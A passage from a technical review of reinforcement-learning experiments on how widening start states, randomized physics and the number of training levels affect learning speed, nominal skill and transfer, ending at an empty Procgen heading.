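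The same applies to the arm experiment, in which Florensa and colleagues compared two ways of covering many start states, and the one that was narrower early in training did better. They didn't train from a single distant start, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether many starts are better than one.

Later work still uses starts near the goal. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) notes that randomly drawn starts and goals tend to be far apart, which makes exploration hard. It therefore picks a start between a random state and the goal, with an optional schedule that begins close to the goal.

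### Starts along a good path

The mismatch coefficient is lowest when training starts in the states that the optimal policy visits. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on a simulated task in which a gripper moves a mug to one of four places on a table. One agent always began from the standard start, while the other began from states drawn from the optimal policy's path. Both were tested from the standard start, yet the agent trained from varied starts learned faster and ended up performing nearly 18% better.

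This result is valuable because the policy was tested on the nominal task, where wider training improved its skill instead of sacrificing some of it for robustness. However, the added starts lay along the way to the goal, so many were easier than the standard start. Sharma and colleagues also ran the comparison on only one task.

They then studied robots that nobody resets between attempts. Their method, MEDAL, trains a second policy to bring the robot back to states resembling those in a few demonstrations, and the main policy practises from there. The table compares MEDAL with ordinary training and with two other methods that return the robot to different states. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over five runs, with each test beginning at the standard start.

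| Where practice starts | Mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard start, with ordinary resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot returns to the standard start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Robot seeks out new states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Robot returns to demonstrated states | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

On the mug task, all three methods without resets beat ordinary training, even the one that tried to return to the standard start. Almost any variety may help on that task, so the 18% gain could be specific to it. On the peg task, ordinary training from a narrow start achieved a perfect score. The other three methods faced a harder problem because the robot could push the peg somewhere difficult to retrieve it from. Still, the perfect score shows that narrow starts can be enough for a goal-reaching task. All the agents had demonstrations in their replay buffers, so they had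 examples of success before they first succeeded themselves.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) had already compared three start distributions on a similar mug task. The simulator placed the agent at the standard start, at a state drawn uniformly from the whole space, or at a state chosen by a curriculum. From the states where the agent could already expect to reach the goal, the curriculum picked the one closest to the standard start. Its choices began near the goal and moved back towards the standard start as the agent improved.

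The curriculum gave the best results in this comparison, which Sharma and colleagues present as learning curves. The simulator placed the agent directly in each start state, so the result doesn't depend on how well the agent could return to one. This result is consistent with Florensa and colleagues' finding that a well-chosen sequence of starts beats a uniform spread. But the 2021 and 2022 comparisons both involve moving a mug to one of four places, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

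### Starts from the agent's own past

An agent can also collect useful start states itself, without demonstrations or a known goal state. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing Starting States for Reinforcement Learning*, stored states from the agent's most rewarding episodes and began some later episodes from them. In one task, an arm had to throw a ball into a target area. The agent received a reward of 1 for a hit and a small penalty for movement.

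Plain PPO failed completely in 80% of 42 training runs, learning to balance or drop the ball to save effort. With the stored starts, every run succeeded, though Tavakoli and colleagues counted a test as a success if at least one of eight throws hit the target. They also included only runs in which the ball had hit the target by chance within the first 50,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that the stored starts helped PPO learn from a lucky hit, but not that they make a first hit more likely.

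Tavakoli and colleagues also tried starting training episodes from stored states on HalfCheetah, Walker and Humanoid, tasks that give reward at every step. Here they stored all recently visited states, not just those from the best episodes. This usually improved PPO's performance, most of all on Humanoid, the most complex robot, but the gains were smaller than in the throwing task. All tests used the normal starts, so these were again gains on the nominal task.

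These gains contrast with the large drops that Reda and colleagues found for Hopper and Walker2D. At least two differences in training could explain this. Only 10% of the experience here came from stored starts, so the agent still trained mainly on the nominal task. The robot had also reached the stored states by its own movements, while broad random poses may include many that it would never reach. The studies used different algorithms and tests, so their results can't be compared directly, but the width of the start distribution alone evidently doesn't determine whether varied starts hurt a walking robot.

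It also matters which past states are used as start states. In *Contrastive Initial State Buffer for Reinforcement Learning*, Messikommer, Song and Scaramuzza (2023) trained a four-legged robot with PPO to walk on stairs and rough ground. In the standard setup, every training episode began in the middle of the map, while the tests began on all the terrains. In the modified versions, 80% of training episodes began from a stored state.

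Starting from randomly chosen stored states sped up the first half of training, but the final reward was 9.58, compared with 9.21 without them, a small difference given the variation between runs. The best method reached 10.90, 18.3% higher than without stored states. It trained a network to group states whose values changed in similar ways after an update, then took starts from every group so that common situations didn't crowd out rare ones. Zhang and colleagues' cluster centres served a similar purpose for the robot that learned to stand up. Starting near past failures, or in the states with the highest estimated value, worked poorly. This fits Florensa and colleagues' preference for starts that are neither hopeless nor already mastered.

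Part of the 18.3% reflects better preparation for the test, since the baseline had to walk to the other terrains before it could practise on them. When Messikommer and colleagues let training episodes begin on every terrain, ordinary PPO did almost as well as their best method had done without those extra starts. Simply using knowledge of the test to widen the start states was therefore about as useful as choosing past states in a sophisticated way.

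The same method helped more in drone racing, where a drone has to pass the early gates before it can practise on the later ones. With stored starts, 90% of training runs produced a drone that could complete the track, compared with 20% without them. When the drone kept failing at the last gate, most of the starts clustered around that gate. The starts spread out again after it had learned the whole track.

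### OmniReset

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, March 2026) applies wide starts on a much larger scale. Their method, OmniReset, mixes easy and hard starts from the beginning of training and keeps the mixture fixed. The designer specifies which object the arm has to move, where the object should end up, and where the arm may work. OmniReset then generates four families of start states.

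| Family | Position of the object | Position of the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Random position on the table | Random position in the workspace |
| Near the object | Random position on the table | Close to a possible grasp, open or closed |
| Stable grasp | Random position in the air | Holding the object |
| Near the goal | At the goal or slightly displaced from it | In contact with the object |

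To generate these states, OmniReset computes 1,000 possible grasps of the object. For starts near the goal, it puts the object in its final position and knocks it loose with small random forces. It removes physically impossible states before training, then draws starts uniformly from the rest.

The start states don't prescribe a route to the goal. In a task where the arm has to fit a drawer into a cabinet, the final policy flips the drawer over and pushes it in without ever gripping it firmly. The stable-grasp starts were therefore not on the final policy's path. Under the theory they would be wasted, but they didn't prevent the policy from learning the task.

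Yin and colleagues trained PPO with the same settings on six tasks, including inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg and stacking cubes. The reward is 1 per step for success, plus up to 0.1 each for bringing the gripper near the object and the object near the goal, minus penalties for jerky or unsafe movement, so it isn't purely sparse. They found that moderate changes to the reward weights made little difference, and they attribute most of the success to the coverage of start states.

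Each task has a Hard version, in which the object can start anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area and the goal position also varies. Three of the tasks also have an Easy version, with a fixed goal and a 2 by 2 cm start area, which is 300 times smaller.

Three rival methods, also based on PPO, each received 100 successful demonstrations. The first added an imitation term to PPO's training objective and used only reaching starts, from which the arm has to complete the whole task. The second began episodes at random points along a demonstration and rewarded the agent for following it. The third began episodes at demonstrated states chosen according to the agent's success rate. All tests used reaching starts.

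OmniReset achieved high success rates throughout, and its policies succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts with the peg, 94% with the table leg and 90% with the drawer. The other methods made some progress on the Easy versions but did poorly on the Hard ones. In the table-leg task, they had moderate success from starts near the goal but made little progress from reaching starts.

#### The perturbation test

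To measure robustness, Yin and colleagues started every policy from the same demonstrated states, so the test didn't favour OmniReset's own starts. They then applied forces of increasing strength and compared each policy's success rate with its undisturbed rate. Small forces sharply reduced the other methods' success, while even large ones barely affected OmniReset's. Because the scores are relative, they measure how quickly performance fell as the forces grew, not how high it was to begin with.

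OmniReset performed the task better than the competing methods and was more robust to disturbance. Practice from varied start states could explain both results, because an arm that has trained from a half-inserted peg or a poor grasp can continue when a disturbance leaves it in a similar position. But the competing methods also relied on demonstrations, and one had an extra reward for following them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of start states.

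#### Wider starts or easier starts

Adding the other three families to the reaching starts widens the training distribution, but it also makes the average start easier, because the gripper is already at the object, or the object is already in the air or near its goal. In the Hopper and Walker2D experiments, widening made the starts harder, because the robots began off balance instead of upright. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, and OmniReset's success doesn't show that wider starts speed up learning when they are no easier.

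The rival methods' results suggest that more varied starts can hurt learning if they are no nearer to the goal. These methods went from partial progress to near failure when the object could start in a larger area that added no starts nearer to the goal. The larger area may not be the only cause, because the Hard versions also varied the goal and spread the 100 demonstrations over more starting positions. TRPO also struggled in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* when the block could start anywhere in a larger square.

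*A Balanced Data Diet* provides more direct evidence than OmniReset that easy starts matter, because removing the starts near the hole made all three of its training runs fail. OmniReset does not include an equivalent test of plain PPO trained from reaching starts alone with the same reward.

An experiment on grasps comes closer to isolating the effect of width. Yin and colleagues trained OmniReset on the Hard table-leg task with broad, moderate and narrow ranges of grasps. Narrower ranges led to slower learning and lower success. Broadening the range doesn't obviously bring the leg closer to its goal, so the benefit is harder to explain by easier starts. But a narrow range may leave out the grasps that work best for screwing in the leg, so the result shows only that a range of relevant grasps helps, not that any extra variety does.

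#### The need for many simulated robots

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of simulated robots that PPO ran in parallel on the Hard table-leg task. With fewer robots, PPO could still learn to finish the task from near the goal, but it needed many robots to learn the whole task from reaching starts. With enough robots, it learned to succeed from near the goal before it succeeded from further away, without a schedule that imposed this order.

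This seems inconsistent with the failure of uniform starts on the ring and key tasks, since those starts also included many near the goal. Batch size may explain the difference, because each update of the TRPO baseline could include only about a hundred failed episodes. OmniReset's reward also gives more guidance, and its families deliberately include the intermediate stages of the task. No experiment has separated these explanations, so it isn't yet known whether a large batch can generally replace choosing the order of the starts.

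Training from scratch took about 8 hours for the peg, 16 for the table leg and 24 for the drawer, on four graphics processors each. OmniReset is therefore more sample-efficient than its rivals but still needs a lot of computation, and a designer with one simulated robot shouldn't expect the same benefit. Success Guided Sampling, a later method that builds on OmniReset, is designed to make better use of such training.

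#### Tests on a real arm

To control a real arm, Yin and colleagues trained another network to imitate the finished policies from camera images, using 80,000 simulated attempts. This network succeeded in 85% of 41 trials with the peg, 56% of 55 trials with the table leg and 15% of 52 trials with the drawer. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task, but it had far less data, so the difference isn't due to start states alone.

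The robot could drop the object and try again, and a trial counted as a failure only if a person had to intervene. On the first try, it succeeded in 22% of trials with the peg, 44% with the leg and 6% with the drawer. Practicing from many start states probably helped it recover from failed attempts, but the training also varied masses, friction and delays, so it is hard to tell how much the start states contributed.

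In the drawer task, the image-based policy succeeded in 84% of simulated attempts but only 15% of real ones. Yin and colleagues report that even small control errors could spoil the flipping movement. Training from more starting positions in the same simulator can't correct contact forces that the simulator gets wrong.

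## Experiments that widen the environment conditions

Domain randomization is the usual remedy for errors in a simulator's physics. In theory, it makes policies more conservative and gives them less practice under each condition. Researchers can measure these drawbacks by training policies on narrower and wider ranges of conditions, then testing them all under the same conditions.

### Five widths and two tests

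Hamed and colleagues ran the broadest recent experiment of this kind, training PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a one-legged robot hop. They used five widths of training distribution: the nominal physics alone, and four ranges called narrow, moderate, broad and extensive. In the randomized versions, the simulator multiplies five physical properties by factors drawn uniformly from the ranges below.

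| Setting | Body mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

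Hamed and colleagues ran every policy through two tests of 15 environments each, with ten episodes per environment. The near-nominal test used the same ranges as narrow training. The shifted test used values for each property from the bands just outside those ranges. The researchers drew the test environments once and reused them for every policy, so differences in scores between training widths can't be due to some policies getting harder test environments.

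This design fills all four cells of the comparison, including the often missing test of a broadly trained policy near the nominal conditions. However, that test covers a narrow range around the nominal conditions. A policy trained with narrow randomization has trained on exactly this range, while a policy trained at fixed physics has trained on only one point in it. If the narrowly randomized policy does better, randomization may have made it slightly more robust without improving its skill under nominal conditions.

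### Transfer did not rise steadily with width

On the near-nominal test, narrow randomization often beat training at fixed physics, but widening the ranges further could reduce the gain. On the shifted test, broad and extensive training didn't consistently beat narrow or moderate training, even though the broad and extensive ranges include every environment in that test and the narrow ranges include none.

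The clearest case is finger-spin, a task in which a robot finger has to keep a hinged object spinning. Narrow randomization worked well for all three algorithms, even in environments outside its training range.

No algorithm consistently benefited more from randomization than the others. SAC gained substantially on two walker tasks, standing and walking, but broader ranges lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. Hamed and colleagues found no evidence that SAC or TD-MPC2 handles randomized physics poorly, a weakness in other algorithms that could help explain PPO's popularity in sim-to-real work.

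### Covering a condition is not the same as practising it

Hamed and colleagues explain the uneven results as a trade-off in which a broader range exposes the policy to more kinds of physics but makes the task harder and leaves less experience in any one region. The table gives a rough measure, calculated from their ranges, of how thinly the experience spreads. It shows the share of training draws in which all five factors fall within each test's ranges, assuming the simulator draws the factors independently.

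| Training range | All five near nominal | All five in the shifted bands |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Under extensive training, only about one draw in 600 resembles the near-nominal test in every respect. Most draws are mixtures, such as a body of nearly normal mass on a very slippery floor. Extensive training also gives about one-sixteenth as much practice in the shifted bands as broad training, although both ranges cover those bands completely.

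The calculation exaggerates the problem, because a policy trained with a body 20% too heavy has learned most of what is needed to control one 14% too heavy. Still, the calculation shows why a training range that includes the test conditions may give little practice on them.

Conservatism could produce the same pattern. The standard versions of all three algorithms choose actions from the current observation, with no memory of earlier steps, so they can't infer the physics from how the robot has been moving. Hamed and colleagues don't separate the loss due to conservatism from the loss due to limited experience.

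### The best run out of several

The transfer results come from the best training run for each combination of task, algorithm and width. Picking the best run may be reasonable for an engineer who will deploy only one policy, but reporting only that run hides unreliable training. Hamed and colleagues used six random seeds for their learning curves. If a wide range made half of all runs fail, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one of six succeeded, and the wide range would look harmless.

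The choice also makes small differences hard to interpret. The published spread is across the 15 test environments, not across training runs, so comparing two widths means comparing two selected runs, either of which may have been lucky. Such luck would make the results rise and fall with width even if the true effect were smooth. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the rule that a wider range reliably transfers better, but weak evidence that any particular width is best for a particular task.

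Training and testing also took place in the same simulator. A real robot can differ from its simulated version in ways that the five factors can't reproduce, and Hamed and colleagues say the next step is to test on real systems.

They plot learning curves for each width, but they don't report in the text how many more steps the wider ranges needed to reach a common score. Two older studies, from 2018 and 2019, also gave narrow and wide training the same amount of experience. When wide training is slower, it reaches a lower final score in such studies, which a reader can easily mistake for a permanent loss of skill.

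### How much nominal skill randomization costs

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares PPO agents trained with and without variation on the two-legged Walker2D for 4 million steps. In one version, the researchers drew a new body mass, wind, friction and gravity for each training episode from a normal distribution around the default values. In another, they kept the physics fixed and added random noise to every motor command. The table gives average returns over 12 training runs, each tested at three strengths of variation.

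| What varies | Strength in the test | Trained without variation | Trained at strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0 | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| Physics | 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| Physics | 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |
| Motor noise | 0 | 3,679 | 3,597 |
| Motor noise | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Motor noise | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |

Training with varied physics lowered the nominal return by 8% and brought no gain in robustness. The policies did slightly worse even at the strength of variation used in training. The returns varied by several hundred points, so the losses may be due to chance, but a large benefit is unlikely. Training with motor noise worked much better. It lowered the nominal return by 2%, but raised the return by 45% at the noise strength used in training and more than doubled it at twice that strength. Motor noise changes at every step, so it isn't an environment condition in the sense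 used here, but the contrast shows that the loss in nominal return depends on what the designer varies.

Comparing agents under their own training conditions can exaggerate the performance lost by varying the physics. In the same runs, varying the physics reduced the return during training by 22%, from 3,129 to 2,445, but reduced the return on the nominal test by only 8%.

Walker2D was one of the tasks that benefited least from varied physics. The researchers also computed a summary score for five tasks by adding up returns over increasingly strong shifts in the physics. Randomizing the physics raised this score by about 6% for Walker2D and for a pendulum on a cart, by 17% for a double pendulum and by 18% for Hopper, and doubled it for HalfCheetah. All five tasks used PPO, so the differences in benefit came from the task. Seven years later, Hamed and colleagues also found that the benefit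 depended on the task, using newer algorithms.

Packer and colleagues had found a similar range of outcomes in 2018. They trained PPO for 15,000 episodes on each of six tasks, four of them small, classic problems such as balancing a pole. On average, PPO succeeded 78% of the time when trained and tested under default conditions, and 71% when trained and tested under random ones. On Hopper, its success rate fell from 86% to 40%. A2C, an older relative of PPO, succeeded in every test episode when trained and tested on randomized CartPole. The test conditions changed along with the training conditions, so these comparisons combine any loss of skill with the effect of a harder test.

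Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that policies trained under default conditions would struggle in the random environments and fail in the extreme ones. The extreme version of HalfCheetah, for example, has a friction coefficient of 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4, on either side of the random range. Narrow training's poor robustness in their experiment is therefore partly due to the test design. An engineer can't use their results to estimate how often narrow training would fail under the variations a particular robot will encounter.

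In a more recent example, randomization barely reduced performance under nominal conditions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that control a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor while trying to leave long intervals between control updates, with a safety system that intervenes when necessary. The researchers randomized only the mass, between 0.6 and 1.4 times its nominal value. When the mass was 0.7 times nominal, randomization cut the safety system's activation rate from 30% to zero for the pendulum, and from 14% to 0.2% for the cart-pole. The quadrotor already coped well and gained almost nothing. At nominal mass, the intervals between updates stayed close to those of agents trained without randomization.

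Varying one property keeps far more of the training near nominal conditions than varying five. More than a third of these training draws fall within 15% of the nominal mass, whereas in Hamed and colleagues' extensive setting, one in 600 falls near nominal on all five properties. The researchers report the nominal figures for the best version of each policy saved during training, which may hide some instability.

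### Choosing the range on real machines

A range can also be too narrow for good performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomization ranges for a humanoid robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the intermediate ranges and 0.27 with the wide ranges. Results for sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The intermediate ranges were expected to do best because the researchers had adjusted them to balance robustness against nominal accuracy. Still, the comparison confirms that error can fall and then rise as the ranges widen.

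The number of varied properties may matter as much as the width of each range. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) used TD3 to train a cart to swing a hanging pendulum upright. Some runs applied the full variation from the first episode, and others increased it gradually from zero. Xu and Tran tested each controller in 100 simulated attempts without disturbance and 100 with severe disturbance, then on a laboratory machine.

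| Properties varied | Range | Increase in variation | Success, undisturbed | Success, severe disturbance | Worked on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 82–83% | No |
| Three | ±5% | Over 100 episodes | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Four | ±10% | Over 500 episodes | 100% | 88% | No |
| Four | ±10% | Immediate | 0% | 0% | No |
| All | ±10% | Over 100 episodes | 100% | 88% | No |
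| All | ±10% | Immediate | 100% | 0% | No |

The only controller that worked on the machine was trained with the least randomization. But it differed from the others in both the number of properties randomized and the width of their ranges, and Xu and Tran didn't train a version of it with immediate variation. They describe the results as evidence from a limited set of experiments.

Gradual widening had a clearer effect. When four properties varied over the full range from the start, the controller never brought the pendulum upright, even without disturbance. Widening the variation gradually to the same range produced a controller that always did, and rewards rose faster during training. Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem with their robot hand when they introduced noise from the first iteration instead of the tenth. In both cases, the width of the final range was less of an obstacle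 than introducing it before the agent had learned the basic movement.

Xu and Tran's results also show why Packer and colleagues counted successes instead of returns. In undisturbed tests, ranking by return would have favored the controller that never succeeded, which had an average reward of about −915, over the successful one trained with gradual variation, which had −1,329.

A designer can also give the agent less to learn. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) write that wide randomization destabilizes training and tends to make policies too cautious. A bigger network and more data can offset this, but the network may then be too large for a car's processor. The researchers instead let a conventional controller, designed for the nominal physics, supply the basic action and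 trained a TD3 agent only to correct it. In simulations with several training seeds, the combined controller's performance varied less than that of either the conventional controller or domain-randomized learning alone.

### Special algorithms and memory

Hamed and colleagues compared three established algorithms in their usual forms. Packer and colleagues had also tested two algorithms designed for varied environments, and these changed the results substantially, sometimes for the worse.

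EPOpt optimizes a milder version of the worst-case objective. After an initial phase in which it uses all episodes, it updates the policy only on the worst 10% of each batch. Packer and colleagues combined it with both PPO and A2C. With PPO, it raised the average success rate under random conditions from 71% to 85%, and nearly doubled it on Hopper. But it did worse than ordinary PPO on the three tasks with only a few discrete actions. With A2C, it generally failed to learn.

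EPOpt with PPO also reached 85% when trained and tested under default conditions, compared with 78% for ordinary PPO. The physics never varied in those runs, so part of EPOpt's advantage probably came from more effective training in general rather than from better preparation for unusual conditions.

RL² uses a recurrent network that keeps its memory over two episodes in the same environment, so the policy can learn how the environment behaves in the first and exploit this in the second. In theory, such a policy should lose much less performance by being conservative, but RL²'s success rate was only 46% with A2C and 22% with PPO, even when the environment never varied. On the pendulum, where training with A2C did work, RL² succeeded in nearly every test under random conditions.

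The recurrent network may have caused part of the poor results. Ordinary PPO succeeded on 78% of attempts at the default tasks with a simple network, but only 27% with a recurrent one. The theorems about memory assume that training has found the best policy, and in these experiments it usually hadn't. With modern algorithms and much more simulated experience, the results could differ.

Surprisingly, PPO with the recurrent network did better when Packer and colleagues trained and tested it under random conditions, succeeding 41% of the time. The results varied widely between runs, so this could partly be luck, but it fits their observation that variation in the environment sometimes stabilizes training enough for the agent to find a better policy.

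Changing the algorithm can also make policies more robust without randomization. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained PPO at fixed physics with an extra reward for varied actions. On Walker2D, PPO with the extra reward had a summary score of 3,272 under shifted physics, compared with 2,233 for PPO trained with randomized physics. On HalfCheetah, randomization scored higher, with 3,748 against 2,678 for the extra reward. The same study compared PPO with TRPO and with DDPG, an off-policy forerunner of TD3, all trained without variation. TRPO was the most robust on Walker2D and PPO on the double pendulum, and no algorithm was consistently best. Hamed and colleagues' finding that no algorithm is favoured extends this older result to policies trained with randomization.

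### Language models that use tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied domain randomization outside physics, to language models that call software tools. Such a model reads a user's request and a list of available tools, then writes a call with the tool's name and inputs. The environment conditions here include the wording of the request, the tools on the list and how reliable those tools are.

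Zhou and colleagues collected 22 kinds of disturbance and sorted them into four groups. The first group rewords the request or the descriptions, or adds typing errors. The second adds a duplicate or similar tool to the list. The third, which they call reward perturbations, gives misleading hints about cost or speed, such as a wrong tool whose name suggests it is fast. The fourth, which they call transition perturbations, makes the first tool call return an error, so the model has to try again.

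Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, all trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and settings on about 4,000 examples each. The first version, published earlier by other researchers, was trained only on clean examples. Zhou and colleagues trained the second on a roughly equal mixture of clean and disturbed examples, and the third only on disturbed examples. They left tool errors out of the training data. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent, then how many percentage points it falls below its clean accuracy under each group of disturbances.

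| Test | Clean training | Mixed training | Fully disturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on all disturbed tasks | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Loss from rewording and typing errors | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss from duplicate or similar tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Loss from misleading hints | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Loss from tool errors | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

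Fully disturbed training reduced the loss from misleading hints by 11.9 points, and mixed training reduced it by 8.6. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a dose effect, in which more disturbance in training gives more robustness. The evidence for this is weak because mixed training had higher clean accuracy, which makes its loss look larger, and the two versions were almost equally accurate over all disturbed tasks. Mixed training also had the largest loss from rewording, but the differences in that loss are well within the margin of error.

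Neither form of disturbed training lowered accuracy on clean tasks. The models trained on the same number of examples, so there is no sign that they needed more data to reach the same clean accuracy. But the clean test has only 199 tasks, and each accuracy is uncertain by about 6.5 points either way, so a real loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

Some of the robustness carried over to disturbances that were missing from training. After fully disturbed training, the model failed 702 tests with tool errors, down from 808. It gave up without making a second call about 240 times instead of 380, but made a wrong call about 460 times instead of 428. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent. In another test, training on rewording and extra tools alone raised a model's accuracy under misleading hints from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that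 also included misleading hints raised it to 30.3%, so direct practice helped much more than transfer from other disturbances.

The nature of the disturbances may explain why clean accuracy didn't drop. A misleading tool name is visible in the prompt and doesn't change which tool is correct. A model that has learned to check descriptions carefully can do the same on a clean list, and being willing to retry after an error doesn't hurt accuracy when no error occurs. One policy can therefore be best under all these conditions. By contrast, there may be no single policy that is best on every floor for a walking robot that can't sense friction.

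On this explanation, how much randomization slows learning depends first on the task, especially on whether the same behaviour works under all conditions or the agent can tell which condition it faces. Width matters more as the number of varied properties grows, because each added property leaves less experience near any one condition. The experiments show no consistent ranking of the established algorithms, although methods that were hard to train even with fixed physics also did badly with randomization. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. To do so, researchers would have to vary the same properties over the same ranges for policies with and without access to the true conditions, and train both until they stopped improving.

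## Experiments on the number and variety of training levels

An agent playing a video game can see much of the level on the screen, so a single policy can play every level well without the cautious compromises a robot must make when it can't observe friction. If training on a wide range of levels still has a drawback in such games, it must arise mainly during learning, because the agent practices each level less and the network has more to learn.

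In these experiments, a program called a level generator turns a number, the seed, into a level with its own layout and obstacles. Researchers draw a fixed set of seeds, train an agent only on the levels they produce, and test it on levels from other seeds. The generalization gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the unseen ones. The same generator usually produces both sets, so a wide gap is rarely due just to harder test levels.

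### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward, so the average score amounts to the percentage of levels solved.

PPO agents were trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one was trained on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The experiment used two image-processing networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives average scores over five runs.

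| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

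After training on 100 levels, both agents solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between the two success rates below 2 percentage points, and the small network needed about 16,000.

The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million different ones, nearly always once each. In the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times. The deeper network still solved 98% of levels, so using skills from one level in others made up for nearly all of the effect of having fewer attempts at each. Without this transfer, a single attempt at each level would have been almost useless.

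The table can also be used to estimate how well a broadly trained policy does on the narrow task, a result that many robot studies leave out. Suppose the nominal task is a set of 100 levels drawn at random from the generator. An agent trained on unlimited levels should on average do as well on these as on any others, which is 98.3% with the deeper network and 90.0% with the small one. The agents trained on only those 100 levels scored 99.4% and 99.5%. Wide training therefore lowered the nominal score by about 1 point with the deeper network and about 9 with the small one, although the game and algorithm were the same. The small network may lack the capacity to play every level well, or it may have needed more than 256 million steps.

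### Higher scores on the training levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two games that require memory, adding a recurrent layer to the deeper network. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent looks for several coins scattered over a larger level, earning 1 point for each coin and 9 more for collecting them all. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the exit of a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide while seeing only the cells around it. Agents trained for 2 billion steps on CoinRun-Platforms and 256 million on RandomMazes.

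| Game | Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| RandomMazes | 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| RandomMazes | 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| RandomMazes | Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

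In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell as the training set grew to 1,600 levels, then rose above its starting point. By the same sampling argument as before, an agent trained on unlimited levels should beat the 100-level agent by about 2 points on the latter's training levels, even though it had almost certainly never seen them. In the mazes, the corresponding lead over the 1,000-level agent should be about 7 points. A uniform penalty for widening can't explain these results, because the broadly trained agents did better on both the narrow and the broad test.

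Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an *implicit curriculum*. Some levels happen to be easier than others, and the agent can learn skills on them that it later needs on harder ones. An agent with few levels can instead memorize a route through each, which helps it little on the next. Memorizing becomes impractical with thousands of levels, and skills that work across levels then also raise the training score.

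Training on CoinRun-Platforms had not finished after 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off near 20 after about 6 billion. The table therefore shows that training on more levels improved sample efficiency, but it doesn't show whether the 100-level agent would eventually have caught up.

### Procgen

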